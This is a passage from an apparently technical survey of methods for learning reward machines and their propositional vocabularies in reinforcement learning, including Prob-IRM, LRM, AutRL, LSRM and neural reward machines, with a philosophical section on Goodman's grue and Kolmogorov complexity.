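Earlier work tried to clean up the uncertain labels. Parac and colleagues describe a method by Verginis and colleagues, adapted from JIRP, that rounds each uncertain reading to true or false and improves its estimate of the labelling function during learning. If the estimate differs too much from the one used to produce the training examples, learning starts again. Prob-IRM, which Parac and colleagues first published in 2024, leaves the readings uncertain. It samples ten definite traces from each uncertain one, using the estimated probability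 of each proposition, then searches for a machine that balances its own length against the weight of the traces it gets wrong. During an episode, the agent keeps a probability for each machine state instead of assuming it knows the current one.

The 2026 version of Prob-IRM replaced lookup tables with neural networks so it could also handle continuous environments. Parac and colleagues tested it on the three Office World tasks, using five sets of ten random maps. In the main tests, they made only the first sensor a task needs unreliable (both the coffee and the mail sensor in the coffee-and-mail task), with a confidence of 100%, 90% or 80% in its readings. They compared Prob-IRM with an agent given a correct handmade machine, a recurrent neural network that has to build its own memory, and ISA.

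- Prob-IRM matched the handmade machine's final performance on the coffee task and the coffee-and-mail task at every noise level. On the four-location task it did so at 100% and 90%, but did worse at 80%, because of one difficult set of maps.
- ISA did well with perfect sensors and deteriorated with noisy ones. On the four-location task with noise, it failed to converge.
- The recurrent network never solved any of the three tasks consistently, even with perfect sensors.

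In Water World, where the agent must touch moving colored balls in a given order, Prob-IRM solved all three tasks at every noise level. ISA failed the hardest task even without noise. Parac and colleagues attribute this to their own setup, which gave ISA many conflicting examples at once and made it time out.

With every sensor at 80%, agents did well on sequences of up to three locations, slightly worse at four and much worse at five. The chance of reading every required location correctly is 51% (0.8³) for three locations and 33% (0.8⁵) for five, before counting false alarms. Longer tasks therefore provide fewer clean examples of success from which to learn a larger machine.

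In one test, noise appears to have changed which machine worked best. When Parac and colleagues made the coffee, office and decoration sensors all unreliable in the coffee task, Prob-IRM outperformed the handmade machine. The handmade machine has an edge straight from the start to success for maps where coffee and the office share a square. With noisy sensors, a little probability moves along that edge at every step. If 0.2% moved per step (an illustrative figure), the agent's belief that it had finished would reach one half after 347 steps, and the program would end the episode. The learned machine let less probability build up. Although it described the designer's task less accurately than the handmade machine, it was a better guide for an agent with those sensors.

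How the program turns probabilities into labels can matter as much as the sensors. In the same noisy setting at 80% confidence, Parac and colleagues counted a proposition as true only when its probability passed a threshold. A threshold of 0.7 worked well, but 0.9 rejected every proposition, so the learner received only empty labels and could not learn any machine.

The weight on simplicity also changed the outcome when the vocabulary was held fixed. Parac and colleagues varied the total penalty for unexplained traces in the coffee-and-mail task. Low totals of 100 and 200 produced compact machines that failed to solve the task reliably, while higher totals did better but varied more between runs. When they stopped giving successes, dead ends and unfinished episodes equal total weight, the first machines for the coffee task captured only the rule about avoiding decorations, because a robot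 moving at random breaks decorations far more often than it delivers coffee.

Parac and colleagues' final example is constructed so that the learner never settles. A robot can go left to A or right to B, and either one completes the task. Each edge in the machine carries a penalty of 6, and the penalties for unexplained traces add up to 10. When the robot has visited A and B equally often, ignoring one of them carries a penalty of 5, which is less than the penalty for a second edge. The learner therefore keeps a machine that accepts only A. As visits to B accumulate, the penalty for ignoring B grows too large, and the learner switches to a machine that accepts only B, then back again. The first few switches take two new episodes each, but the number grows exponentially in the long run and reaches about 500 million by the hundredth machine, so they consider endless cycling unlikely in practice.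 A proposition that is true at both A and B would remove the problem, since a single edge would then cover every success.

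## Is there a neutral vocabulary in which to measure simplicity?

In the light-switch example, the terms of each vocabulary could be defined in the other, yet the two vocabularies made different tasks look simple. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), Nelson Goodman used an example about emeralds to argue against the idea that a neutral vocabulary could settle which task is really simpler.

### Green and grue

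Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman introduces the word "grue", which applies to things examined before some future time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the same observations, but they make different predictions about emeralds not examined before t.

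Goodman argues that the definition of "grue" mentions a date only because it is written in terms of "green" and "blue", so the date is no reason to dismiss the word. He introduces a second word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to other things if they are green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, and that definition mentions the date too. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, points out that swapping "green" with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen" turns one set of definitions into the other. Any formal advantage of "green" therefore has a counterpart for "grue".

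The same symmetry can hold between propositions. Suppose a robot handles gems that are all green or blue, and "late" is true of a gem that nobody examined before t. Then

grue = green XOR late, and green = grue XOR late.

These formulas match those for the light with two switches, with "late" in place of the unused upstairs switch. So the guards for "pick up a green gem" and "pick up a grue gem" also swap lengths when "grue" replaces "green" in the vocabulary.

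The symmetry also limits any learner that receives only labels and rewards, though this argument is not from a published source. The training records of the two light-switch robots are identical, except that one has p (the downstairs switch is up) where the other has q (the light is on). A learner that ignores names therefore returns the same machine for both robots. But to reward turning on the light, the first robot needs the guard p XOR t and the second needs q, so the learner must be wrong about at least one of them, whether it measures simplicity in states, literals or bits.

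Norton reaches a similar conclusion about Goodman's argument. If two descriptions are perfectly symmetric, only facts outside them can show that they describe different things, and without such facts they may be two notations for the same thing. Such facts are available in ordinary life, so according to Norton the argument defeats only methods of induction that cannot use them. That includes the method of a learner that sees only labels, because the difference between p and q lies in the labelling function, which the learner never examines.

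### Natural predicates

One response to Goodman is that some predicates are better suited to induction than others. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, related the puzzle to an innate human flair for natural kinds, which are roughly groups of things that belong together. David Lewis later proposed a standard that does not depend on human psychology. In his account, a few basic properties are perfectly natural, and any other property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of those.

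To use either idea, a designer would have to rank labelling functions. By Quine's standard, a proposition would qualify if people found the raw states where it holds similar to one another. By Lewis's standard, the designer would need a list of basic properties of raw states and a language for building definitions from them. The two rankings can differ. People recognize a coffee machine easily, but defining one in terms of basic physics would take a very long definition. The definition of "within two meters of the north wall" would be much shorter, so by Lewis's standard a task about walls could be simpler than a task about coffee.

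Quine also held that the complement of a natural predicate need not be natural, so "not black" may be unsuitable for induction even if "black" is suitable. Most guard languages don't make this distinction, because a proposition and its negation each count as one literal. ISA's ban on guards made up only of negated propositions makes it crudely.

Requiring propositions to be natural probably rules out "grue". The article *The New Riddle of Induction* argues that evolution had no reason to build an arbitrary date into color vision, and a designer can check a detector's code for one. But the reversals in the earlier examples arose with ordinary propositions, such as "the downstairs switch is up", "the light is on", having coffee and having mail. A rule that admits only natural propositions would admit all of these, and the choice among them would still decide which task had the smaller reward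 machine.

### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Another response is to measure simplicity in a general programming language, where the choice of language is supposed to matter little. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K_U(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the universal computer U output x. A universal computer can imitate any other, and choosing U amounts to choosing a programming language. The output x could be a full description of a task as a rule about raw states.

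The *invariance theorem* states that for any two universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses a translator that lets U run V's programs. Putting the translator in front of any program for V makes it a program for U, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the translator's length. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer translator, which depends on U and V but not on x.

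A fixed constant c hardly matters when x is very long, but most of the reward machines in the earlier examples take fewer than 60 bits, and a translator of only 50 characters, at 8 bits each, takes 400. Changing the language could add up to c bits to one task's complexity and subtract up to c from another's, so the theorem guarantees that the two keep their order only if their complexities differ by more than 2c, which here is 800 bits. Two tasks that each take between 20 and 60 bits differ by at most 40, so the theorem doesn't guarantee their order.

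A much smaller change of language can also reverse the order. Suppose that in some language the coffee task takes 8 bits and the mail task takes 25, as in the table code for the cup-sensor robot. We can define a new language in which the program "0" means the mail task, and "1" followed by any program from the old language means what that program meant there. The new language is still universal, but the coffee task now takes 9 bits and the mail task takes 1. A designer does much the same thing by adding the proposition "the task has just been completed" to a vocabulary.

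Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, observes that a suitable choice of universal machine can make any finite sequence as simple as we like, and sees no principled way to pick out the most natural machine. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that under the invariance theorem, the complexities per symbol given by two fixed machines converge as sequences get longer. But if we fix the sequence first and then choose the machines, the difference "can be literally anything", and a designer comparing two small tasks is in this second situation.

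The theorem also applies only to languages that can express every program, so it does not cover the size measures that reward-machine learners use. Guards written as an "or" of conjunctions cannot express every program. For the light with several switches, the two guards differ in length by 3 literals with two switches, 11 with three and 5,119 with ten, so no constant bounds the difference.

Some researchers have hoped that Kolmogorov complexity could justify Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. They rely on Ray Solomonoff's prediction method, which gives more weight to sequences that have shorter programs. Solomonoff proved that the method's predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever the source of the data is *effective*, meaning roughly that a program can approximate its probabilities. This proof seems to show that preferring simplicity leads to the truth.

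Sterkenburg's 2016 paper rejects this conclusion. By a theorem of Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, the predictors we get by varying the universal machine are exactly the Bayesian predictors that put an effective prior on all effective sources. But a Bayesian predictor converges to the truth whenever its prior gives the true source some weight, whether or not the prior favors simpler sources. The guarantee of convergence therefore comes from assuming that the true source is effective, and choosing a universal machine is the same as choosing a prior. The thesis about vocabularies is a similar claim about much weaker languages.

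In the setting Sterkenburg analyzes, there is a limit to how much a poor choice of vocabulary can increase a predictor's loss. The total expected excess loss is at most −log₂ of the prior weight on the true source. If a task's weight is 2^(−size), the bound for the coffee task is 8 bits with the cup sensor and about 25 bits with the tray sensor. An extra 17 bits of loss matters little for a predictor that keeps seeing the true rewards. But in the building with one-way doors, the coffee and mail tasks give the same rewards, so training never corrects a wrong choice between them. After deployment, a robot that takes its rewards from the learned machine doesn't see the true ones.

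### Charging for the labelling function

So far, the designer's propositions have been free. A *two-part code* charges for them as well:

total size = bits for the labelling function + bits for the machine that reads its labels.

Take a grid of 16 cells and two propositions, "coffee" and "office", which allow four labels. A table that gives one label to each cell takes 16 · log₂ 4 = 32 bits. The machine for "coffee, then office" has two non-terminal states, four labels and three possible next states, which takes 2 · 4 · log₂ 3, or about 13 bits. The total is about 45 bits. (The calculations in this part are illustrations, not published results, and they leave out rewards and short headers.)

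Counting these bits fixes several problems. A third, irrelevant proposition now adds 16 bits to the labelling table and about 13 to the machine, so surplus propositions increase the total. The total also includes any memory moved from the machine into a detector. For example, the detector for "at the coffee machine ten steps ago" needs 1,024 states, so its transition table takes 1,024 · 2 · 10 = 20,480 bits.

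A two-part code can also give a reason to prefer one vocabulary to another. A machine that reads the 16 cells directly, without labels, takes 2 · 16 · log₂ 3, or about 51 bits, for "coffee, then office". For ten tasks of this size that all use coffee and office, ten such machines take about 507 bits, while one shared labelling function and ten small machines take about 159. Propositions that many tasks share save more bits than it takes to define them, but a proposition tailored to one task usually does not. Which vocabulary the code favours depends on which ten tasks we include.

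In the coffee-and-mail example, counting the bits needed to specify the labelling removes the advantage that each robot's sensors gave to one task. If we treat all corridors as one place, four places and two flags give 16 raw states. A table for the single proposition "at the office with coffee" takes 16 bits, and a one-state machine that gives reward when that proposition is true takes 2 more. The mail task also takes 18 bits, with the proposition "at the office with mail".

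The table also removes nearly every other preference. Marking any set of raw states takes 16 bits, so all 65,536 tasks of the form "reach one of these raw states" take 18 bits each. To generalize beyond the raw states it has visited, a learner needs a language in which some labellings are shorter than others.

Suppose the traces from the 4 × 4 grid establish that the cells in rows 1, 2 and 4 of the left column supply coffee, and that no cell in the other columns does. The robot has never entered the left column's cell in row 3. We could describe the coffee cells with the full table, with a list of cells (each needing 4 bits for its position and 2 for its label), or with a list of rectangles (each needing 2 bits for each of its four sides and 2 for its label). The office adds the same amount to both rows of the table below.

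| Cells that supply coffee | Full table | List of cells | List of rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three known cells | 32 bits | 18 bits | 20 bits |
| The whole left column | 32 bits | 24 bits | 10 bits |

If we describe the labelling function by listing cells, the shortest description leaves the unvisited cell without coffee. If we use rectangles, the shortest description puts coffee in that cell, and a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit makes this 1,024 times as probable as the alternative. The reward machine is the same in every case, so the reversal now comes from the language that describes the labelling function rather than from the choice of propositions.

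A richer language also changes the other description lengths. A short program can store the last ten readings in a list, so the detector that took 20,480 bits as a transition table might take a few hundred bits as code. Sterkenburg's 2016 paper makes no claim about minimum description length, the statistical approach that uses such codes. But Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter notes that every way of assigning description lengths corresponds to a probability distribution in which shorter descriptions have higher probability. What counts as simple therefore depends on the description method, just as what counts as probable depends on the distribution.

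### The case for the designer's vocabulary

If every language favors some tasks, a designer can reasonably choose one that favors the right tasks. Sterkenburg argues that every learning method a computer can run needs an *inductive bias*, meaning assumptions that help it in some circumstances and hurt it in others, and recommends thinking hard about which bias to have. On this view, an engineer who supplies "coffee" and "office" is giving the learner useful knowledge. People who assign work to an office robot think in terms of coffee, mail and offices, so a prior that treats tasks described in those terms as simple gives more weight to the tasks the robot is likely to get, whereas a neutral prior, even if one existed, would not use this knowledge.

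The vocabulary also makes learning feasible. In Office World, the two-state transition table for "coffee, then office" takes about 342 bits over the 108 squares but only about 29 over the nine labels that occur. If the raw states were camera images, the table over raw states would be too large to write out. In *Searching for Markovian Subproblems to Address Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues contrast their method, LRM, with earlier work that learned finite-state machines directly over observations. Because LRM learns over labels, it can also work when the observations are continuous or very numerous.

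Their hardest test, the 2-keys domain, shows how much a good vocabulary can contribute. An agent must open two locked doors to reach a coffee machine. Each door needs its own key, and the agent can carry only one key at a time. Each episode randomly places both keys in a red room, both in a blue room, or one in each. The agent sees only the room it is in. The propositions describe the room's color, the objects in it and whether the agent is carrying a key. With these propositions, a handmade seven-state machine can track everything the agent needs to remember. For example, if the agent finds only one key in the red room, the other must be in the blue room.

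Toro Icarte and colleagues gave LRM up to ten machine states and 200,000 steps of random exploration before its first search for a machine. In this domain and two simpler ones, LRM clearly outperformed four standard deep-learning methods, three of which had recurrent memory. Those methods made little progress even after 5 million steps. Within 100 search steps, LRM usually found a machine that scored at least as well on its training data as the handmade one. Each domain had one well-chosen set of propositions, so the results show the benefit of a good vocabulary but not how much worse LRM would do with a bad one.

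The defense works best when the designer knows what kind of task to expect but not which one. It is weaker when the designer chose the propositions for another reason, such as which sensors were cheap or which variables the simulator already exposed. The tray-sensor robot had accurate detectors and a sufficient labelling, but its vocabulary favored mail because someone had put a sensor in the mail tray. The bias reflected the hardware rather than the designer's knowledge of the task. Goodman (1984) similarly argues that a way of sorting things is neither true nor false, but the wrong one makes an induction invalid even if its conclusion happens to be true.

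It also fails when the designer's knowledge is incomplete. LRM's search assumes that a perfect machine exists for the given labelling function, but none does when good and bad coffee share a label. LRM detects a mistake when a label appears that its current machine had ruled out at that point. It then adds the episode to its data and searches for a better machine. But a difference in reward between two episodes with identical labels never triggers this check, and the new search uses the same propositions as the old one.

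## How can the propositions be learned together with the machine?

A learner that can revise its propositions as well as its machine can correct mistakes that LRM cannot. If good and bad coffee share a label but come from different squares, the learner can give the squares different labels and try again. It has to search at the same time for a labelling function and a machine that together reproduce the data.

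Learning the propositions as well as the machine makes the search much larger. If each of the 16 cells in a small grid can have one of four labels, there are 4¹⁶ possible labellings, about 4.3 billion, before we count any machines. A learner may find that two cells have the same effect on the task, but a person still has to look at them and name them "coffee".

### Every raw step as its own letter

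Christoffersen and colleagues avoid choosing labels by treating each pair of a raw state and an action as a separate letter. Their method, AutRL, learns an automaton over those letters and, like JIRP, alternates between training the agent and inferring a new automaton. An optimizer searches for an automaton that predicts which episodes earned a reward of 1 and which earned 0, and favors those with few states and transitions. In the experiments, AutRL replaced its automaton only when the agent's average reward was low.

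One test used a corridor of ten squares. The agent starts somewhere in the left half and has 30 steps to reach the right end and then the left end. With two actions there are 20 letters, but the task needs only three groups of them: two letters for the right end, two for the left end, and the other 16, which have no effect. Each group acts as one label, so we could read a labelling off the finished automaton, although the paper doesn't do this.

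In all four test domains, AutRL found a good policy in fewer environment steps than Recurrent-PPO, a standard method whose neural network has its own memory. One domain was a 5 × 5 grid with 100 letters, where 10% of successes went unrewarded and 10% of actions had random outcomes. If the raw states were camera images, nearly every image would be a new letter, and Christoffersen and colleagues list such environments as an open challenge.

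The preference for simplicity also needed tuning. The penalty on transitions ranged from 0.01 to 0.6 across domains, and the cap on states was 14 in one domain and five in the others. Two runs in the corridor produced different automata. Both supported optimal behavior, but one did not classify every episode correctly.

### Hidden triggers

In *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, Hyde and Santos (2024) learn a full reward machine from raw states, actions and rewards. They look for *reward conflicts*, which are recorded steps with the same raw state, action and next raw state but different rewards. In Office World, for example, the same step into the office gives a reward of 1 if the agent has coffee and 0 if it doesn't. The machine must be in different states on these two occasions, so something earlier in the episode must have caused the difference.

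Hyde and Santos find the separating steps with an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables are whole numbers. For a machine with K states, each recorded step has K² yes-or-no variables. Exactly one of them is 1, and it gives the machine states before and after the step. Four constraints make the result a reward machine:

- Every episode starts in the same initial machine state.
- Each step starts in the machine state where the previous step ended.
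- From a given machine state, the same raw step (s, a, s′) always leads to the same next machine state.
- If the raw step and both machine states are the same, the reward is the same too.

A *hidden trigger* is a raw step that moves the machine from one state to another. The program minimises the number of triggers,

z = Σ I(s, a, s′, i, j), summed over all observed raw steps and all pairs of machine states i ≠ j,

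where I is 1 if the raw step takes the machine from i to j and 0 otherwise. The search starts with K = 2 and adds a state whenever no solution exists. Like ISA, it therefore minimises states first and uses a finer count to choose among machines with that many states.

The finer count partly measures the labelling function. If the agent has entered the coffee square from the left and from above, the machine may need two triggers. A guard written by a designer needs only the literal "coffee". (This example is not in the paper.) Each extra way of entering a square adds to the count, much as each extra cell did in the code that listed coffee cells one by one.

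As in JIRP, Hyde and Santos gathered episodes and solved the problem again whenever one contradicted the current machine. They also assumed that the machine never returns to a state it has left, which made solving much faster. A task with a loop would need extra states under this assumption, but none of their tasks needed them.

The table shows their results in Office World, where the learner received neither the propositions nor the labelling function. The figures are approximate averages over ten trials.

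| Task | Machine states | Episodes in the program | Total solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee to the office | 2 | 4 | 0.1 s |
| Mail to the office | 2 | 8 | 0.6 s |
| Coffee and mail to the office | 3.2 | 39 | 4,200 s |
| Visit A, B, C, D in order | 4 | 44 | 12,000 s |

ISA, which receives the propositions, was far faster on the last two tasks, although the experiments also differ in other ways. Hyde and Santos's agents earned optimal rewards on all four tasks. For the coffee-and-mail task, however, the learned machine sometimes had fewer than the four states the task needs. The agent had settled on one order of collecting the two items, and the machine did not cover the other order. An agent that later collected them in that order could get the wrong reward.

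Rewards along the way make the search much easier. In a second environment, Breakfastworld, the agent cooks, eats and leaves. It loses 0.1 reward for cooking once and another 0.3 for cooking a second time, but eating then gives a reward of 2 instead of 1. With all rewards visible, the program needed about 6 episodes and 4 seconds. When the agent received the total only on leaving, the program needed about 22 episodes and 1,100 seconds. For a longer task that also included washing up, the program took about 154 seconds with all rewards visible, but with only the final total it reached no stable solution in 100,000 seconds. An early reward that differs between two episodes separates their machine states, which leaves fewer possibilities for the later steps.

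### Guards over regions of the raw state

In a continuous environment, the agent almost never visits exactly the same point twice, so a list of raw steps is of little use. Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines have guards that can cover whole regions. Their learning method, LSRM, follows the same loop as JIRP but infers these guards along with the machine.

LSRM replaces JIRP's SAT solver with an SMT solver, which can handle arithmetic as well as true-or-false variables. LSRM has two versions, which leave different amounts of work to the user.

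In the version with *given formulas*, the user lists the conditions that may serve as guards. The solver chooses which of them to use, which machine states the guarded transitions connect and what rewards those transitions give. Because the list is fixed, the program can check beforehand which pairs of formulas can be true at the same time, and it forbids each such pair from guarding different transitions out of the same state. The user no longer writes a labelling function but still needs to know which regions could matter.

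In the version with *formula templates*, the user supplies only the form of the guards, and the solver fills in the numbers. Krug and Neider used a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each component of the raw state:

lower limit ≤ x < upper limit, for every component x.

The solver may also use the outside of a box. Because boxes can overlap, two transitions could apply at once. To prevent this, each guard requires its own template to hold and all other templates of that machine state to fail. According to Krug and Neider, first-order reward machines cannot find such limits, because the designer has to supply each interval in advance.

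The user also fixes the number of templates for each machine state. LSRM finds a machine with the fewest states for that number, but it does not select for larger boxes or rounder limits. If some raw states satisfy no guard, the program adds a self-loop that gives a reward of 0 there. None of the recorded episodes uses this default, but it determines the reward in places the agent has not been.

Krug and Neider prove that, if the agent observes all sequences of raw states infinitely often, LSRM converges with probability 1 to a machine that gives the right rewards. The given formulas must also be sufficient to build such a machine, or the templates must be able to express the true guards.

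They tested LSRM on a 15 by 11 Office World map, in one version with discrete squares and another with continuous positions. One task was the tour of the two inner offices described earlier, and another was a tour of three corners. A third task used Mountain Car, a standard environment where an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. In their version, the car has to climb the right hill, return to the valley and almost stop, then climb the left hill.

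With discrete squares, both versions of LSRM learned optimal policies. In the continuous environments they learned good but not optimal ones. Agents given the correct machine did too, so the neural networks that estimate values probably explain much of the shortfall. Ordinary Q-learning did badly because it has no memory. A deep network that saw the last 100 raw states also did badly, even though that should have been enough history.

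Krug and Neider compared the learned machines with the true one for the tour of the inner offices. With given formulas, the learned machine had one state fewer, because the true machine has a final state that the agent never uses. The learned machine still gave the correct reward in every possible episode. With templates and discrete squares, the edges of the boxes differed from the true ones only between grid positions, where the agent cannot be. With continuous positions, each edge of the box around the left inner office was off by at most about 0.002. The agent could land in the thin strips between the learned and true edges and get the wrong reward, but its policy was still effective.

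### Labels inferred from an expert's behavior

Shehab and colleagues infer the labels and the machine from an expert's behavior, without seeing any rewards. Their learner is given the probability that the expert takes each action in each raw state after each possible history, a model of how the environment responds to actions, and an upper limit on the number of machine states.

The expert's choice of action depends only on the current raw state and the machine state. Suppose a robot in a corridor turns towards the coffee machine after one history and towards the office after another. Its raw state is the same both times, so the two histories must lead to different machine states. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair a *negative example*.

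The learner turns this into a satisfiability problem with two groups of true-or-false variables. One group records the label of each raw state, and the other records the next machine state for each combination of machine state and label. Each raw state must have exactly one label, and each combination exactly one next machine state. The learner also fixes the label of the first raw state, which removes some solutions that differ only in label names.

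For each raw state k, the two groups of variables together determine a matrix Mₖ. It has a 1 in row j and column i if the label of k takes the machine from state i to state j, and 0 elsewhere. For a history τ that visits raw states k₁, k₂, …, kₜ, the product

v(τ) = Mₖₜ · … · Mₖ₂ · Mₖ₁ · (1, 0, …, 0)ᵀ

is a column of zeros with a single 1, which marks the machine state at the end of τ. For every negative example {τ, τ′}, the solver must make v(τ) ≠ v(τ′). The rewards come later, from a separate method that looks for rewards under which the expert's behavior is optimal.

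#### How long the histories must be

The number of possible histories is infinite, but Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length

l* = |S| · u_max²

are enough, where |S| is the number of raw states and u_max is the limit on machine states. A labelling and machine that satisfy all negative examples up to this length satisfy all longer ones too.

To prove this, they run the true machine and the learned one side by side on the same history. At each step, the situation consists of a raw state, a state of the true machine and a state of the learned machine, so there are at most |S| · u_max² situations. A longer history must repeat a situation, and cutting out the loop gives a shorter history that ends in the same situation. If a long negative example contradicts the learned machine, repeated cutting turns it into a short one that also contradicts it.

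For 16 raw states and four machine states, l* is 256, whereas histories of nine steps were enough in the experiments.

#### Results on the 4 × 4 grid

In the warehouse task, a robot goes back and forth between a pickup cell and a drop-off cell and avoids four dangerous cells. The solver found 12 solutions. All had the correct groups of cells and the correct machine, and they differed only in the names of labels and machine states. In the patrol task, the robot visits areas A, B, C and D in order. The solver found 36 solutions, which also differed only in names, because there are six ways to name the three machine states other than the initial one and six ways to name the three labels that the first cell does not have. Changing the shapes of the areas did not affect this result.

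The drawback of this approach is the number of histories it must handle. The patrol task had about 382,000 histories of up to nine steps and 414 million negative examples, which took almost 25 gigabytes to store. Shehab and colleagues therefore gave the solver a random sample of the negative examples.

They also developed a method that chooses which histories to examine. It first solves the problem with short histories, which leaves many candidates, and then repeats these steps:

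1. Take a sample of the remaining candidates, each of which is a labelling with a machine.
2. Generate pairs of slightly longer histories that end in the same raw state.
3. For each pair, count how many candidates put the two histories in the same machine state and how many put them in different ones. The smaller of the two counts is the pair's score.
4. Look up the expert's behavior after the pairs with the highest scores.
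5. If the expert acts differently after the two histories of a pair, add the pair as a negative example and solve the problem again.

The best possible pair of histories splits the sample in half. If the pair turns out to be a negative example, it eliminates the half that put both histories in the same machine state. If the expert acts the same way after both histories, the pair eliminates nothing, because an expert can have the same plan in two different machine states.

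In the warehouse task, more than 150,000 candidates fitted the histories of up to three steps, and the method kept 10,000 of them. With samples of 100 candidates, all 15 trials had narrowed to the 12 correct solutions by 12 steps. Choosing pairs at random made no useful progress even at 20 steps. In the patrol task, the method started with 1,152 candidates from histories of up to six steps. With samples of 200, about 97% of 30 trials reached the 36 correct solutions by 13 steps, while random choice still left 378 candidates on average.

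On a grid of 16 cells, the method stored 292,000 negative examples instead of 414 million and took about 3,500 seconds instead of 7,200. Shehab and colleagues assume exact knowledge of the expert's probabilities, which in practice one would have to estimate from recorded behavior.

### Learning with gradients

The solvers above choose among discrete labellings. Neural networks can instead adjust a labelling gradually, so the raw states can be images. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) presents such a method for the case where the designer knows the machine but not the labelling function. The designer might specify "visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order" without telling the agent what a pickaxe looks like. Learning which observations a symbol refers to is called *symbol grounding*, and the network that does it is a *grounder*.

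A neural reward machine replaces each definite label and machine state with probabilities:

p(t) = g(s(t))

q(t) = Σⱼ pⱼ(t) · q(t−1) · Tⱼ

r(t) = q(t) · R

where

- s(t) is the raw state at step t, and g is the grounder,
- p(t) lists the probability of each symbol, and pⱼ(t) is the probability of symbol j,
- q(t) lists the probability of each machine state,
- Tⱼ is a table of the machine's transitions when it reads symbol j,
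- R is a table of the rewards that belong to each machine state,
- r(t) lists the predicted probability of each possible reward.

Suppose a machine starts in u₀, moves to u₁ on "coffee" and otherwise stays where it is, and gives a reward of 1 only in u₁. If the grounder assigns coffee a probability of 0.7, then q(t) puts 0.7 on u₁, and the predicted probability of a reward of 1 is also 0.7. If the reward is 1, the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. Every operation in the equations is differentiable, so training can backpropagate this loss to the grounder and raise the probability of coffee for that image. The agent's policy receives the raw state and q(t).

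Rewards that arrive only at the end of a task give the grounder little to learn from. Success at visiting the pickaxe, lava and door in any order, for example, shows only that the last observation was one of the three. Umili and colleagues therefore used rewards that rise as the machine gets closer to its goal. Their agents performed better than agents with recurrent networks and came close to agents given the correct labelling function, especially when the raw state was a position instead of an image.

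#### Learning the machine as well

Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, also learn the machine. They replace the known tables with adjustable numbers θ_T and θ_R:

T = softmax(θ_T / τ)

R = softmax(θ_R / τ)

p(t) = softmax(g(s(t)) / τ)

The equations for q(t) and r(t) stay the same. The softmax function turns any list of numbers into probabilities, and lowering the temperature τ, which is between 0 and 1, shifts probability toward the largest number. For example, scores of 2 and 1 become 73% and 27% when τ is 1, 88% and 12% when τ is 0.5, and almost exactly 100% and 0% when τ is 0.1. As τ approaches 0, the model behaves more like an ordinary reward machine. The experiments used τ = 0.5.

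At regular intervals, the program trains all three parts on recorded episodes by comparing predicted rewards with actual ones. In the coffee example, training could now reduce the loss by making the grounder more confident, by letting another symbol lead to u₁, or by giving u₀ a reward of 1 as well. Only further episodes can show which change was right.

Dewidar and Umili tested eight tasks in a small grid world with several kinds of item. Using a, b, c and d for the items, the tasks were:

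| Items to visit | Items to avoid |
|---|---|
| a and b in any order | none |
| a, b and c in any order | none |
| a, then b | none |
| a, then b, with c at any time | none |
| a and b in any order | c |
| a and b in any order | c and d |
| a, then b | c |
| a, then b | c and d |

The raw state was the agent's position in one environment and a 64 × 64 pixel image in the other. Dewidar and Umili compared the fully learnable machine with an agent that used a recurrent network, running each method five times per task. The machine generally earned more reward, especially on tasks with items to avoid. They think this is because stepping on a forbidden item brings an immediate penalty, which makes it clear which observation mattered. Results were similar for positions and images.

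The designer has to choose the number of symbols and the number of machine states. Dewidar and Umili supplied the true number of symbols, five, which they describe as unrealistic for many real problems. They tried five and 30 machine states and found almost no difference in reward. The loss measures only how well the machine predicts rewards, so it doesn't favor a machine that uses fewer of its 30 states. The results cover only the agent's reward, so they don't establish that any learned symbol corresponds to a particular item.

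### Learning detectors for a fixed vocabulary

Other methods learn only the detectors and leave the list of propositions to the designer. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict labels from raw states, using recorded episodes in which every step already has the correct label. A person can then write any reward machine over the vocabulary, and the agent uses the network's labels to compute its own rewards, so it needs no further rewards from the environment.

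In their image-based grid world, the propositions are red, green, blue, triangle and circle. The training data were 5,000 episodes of 100 random moves each. The agent then learned to visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in that order in every test episode, although only about 4% of the random episodes had done so. A second environment simulates a robot arm with two drawers and three boxes, and its training data were 350 episodes in which a person controlled the arm. The person never deliberately handled more than one box in an episode, but the agent still learned to pick up all three in order.

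Li and colleagues compared this with a network that learned to predict the rewards of whole tasks from the same data. Agents trained on those predictions scored zero or less on all seven test tasks, even though the network had seen the tasks in advance. Much of the difference is probably because individual propositions such as "red" occur often in the data, while complete tasks are rare.

The robot arm also needed guidance between rewards, because random movements almost never pick up a box. For each proposition and its negation, the method uses the recorded data to estimate how close the agent is to making it true. It takes the maximum of these estimates for "or" and the minimum for "and", which gives a rough measure of progress toward satisfying any guard. Without this measure, the agent received no reward on any of the robot tasks.

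Labelled data are unnecessary if the designer knows the tasks. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) trains a grounder from 10,000 known temporal-logic formulas that each specify a task. For each recorded episode, the program converts the episode's formula into a machine, puts that machine's transitions and rewards into a neural reward machine, and adjusts only the grounder. The agent gets 1 for completing the task, −1 for making it impossible and 0 otherwise.

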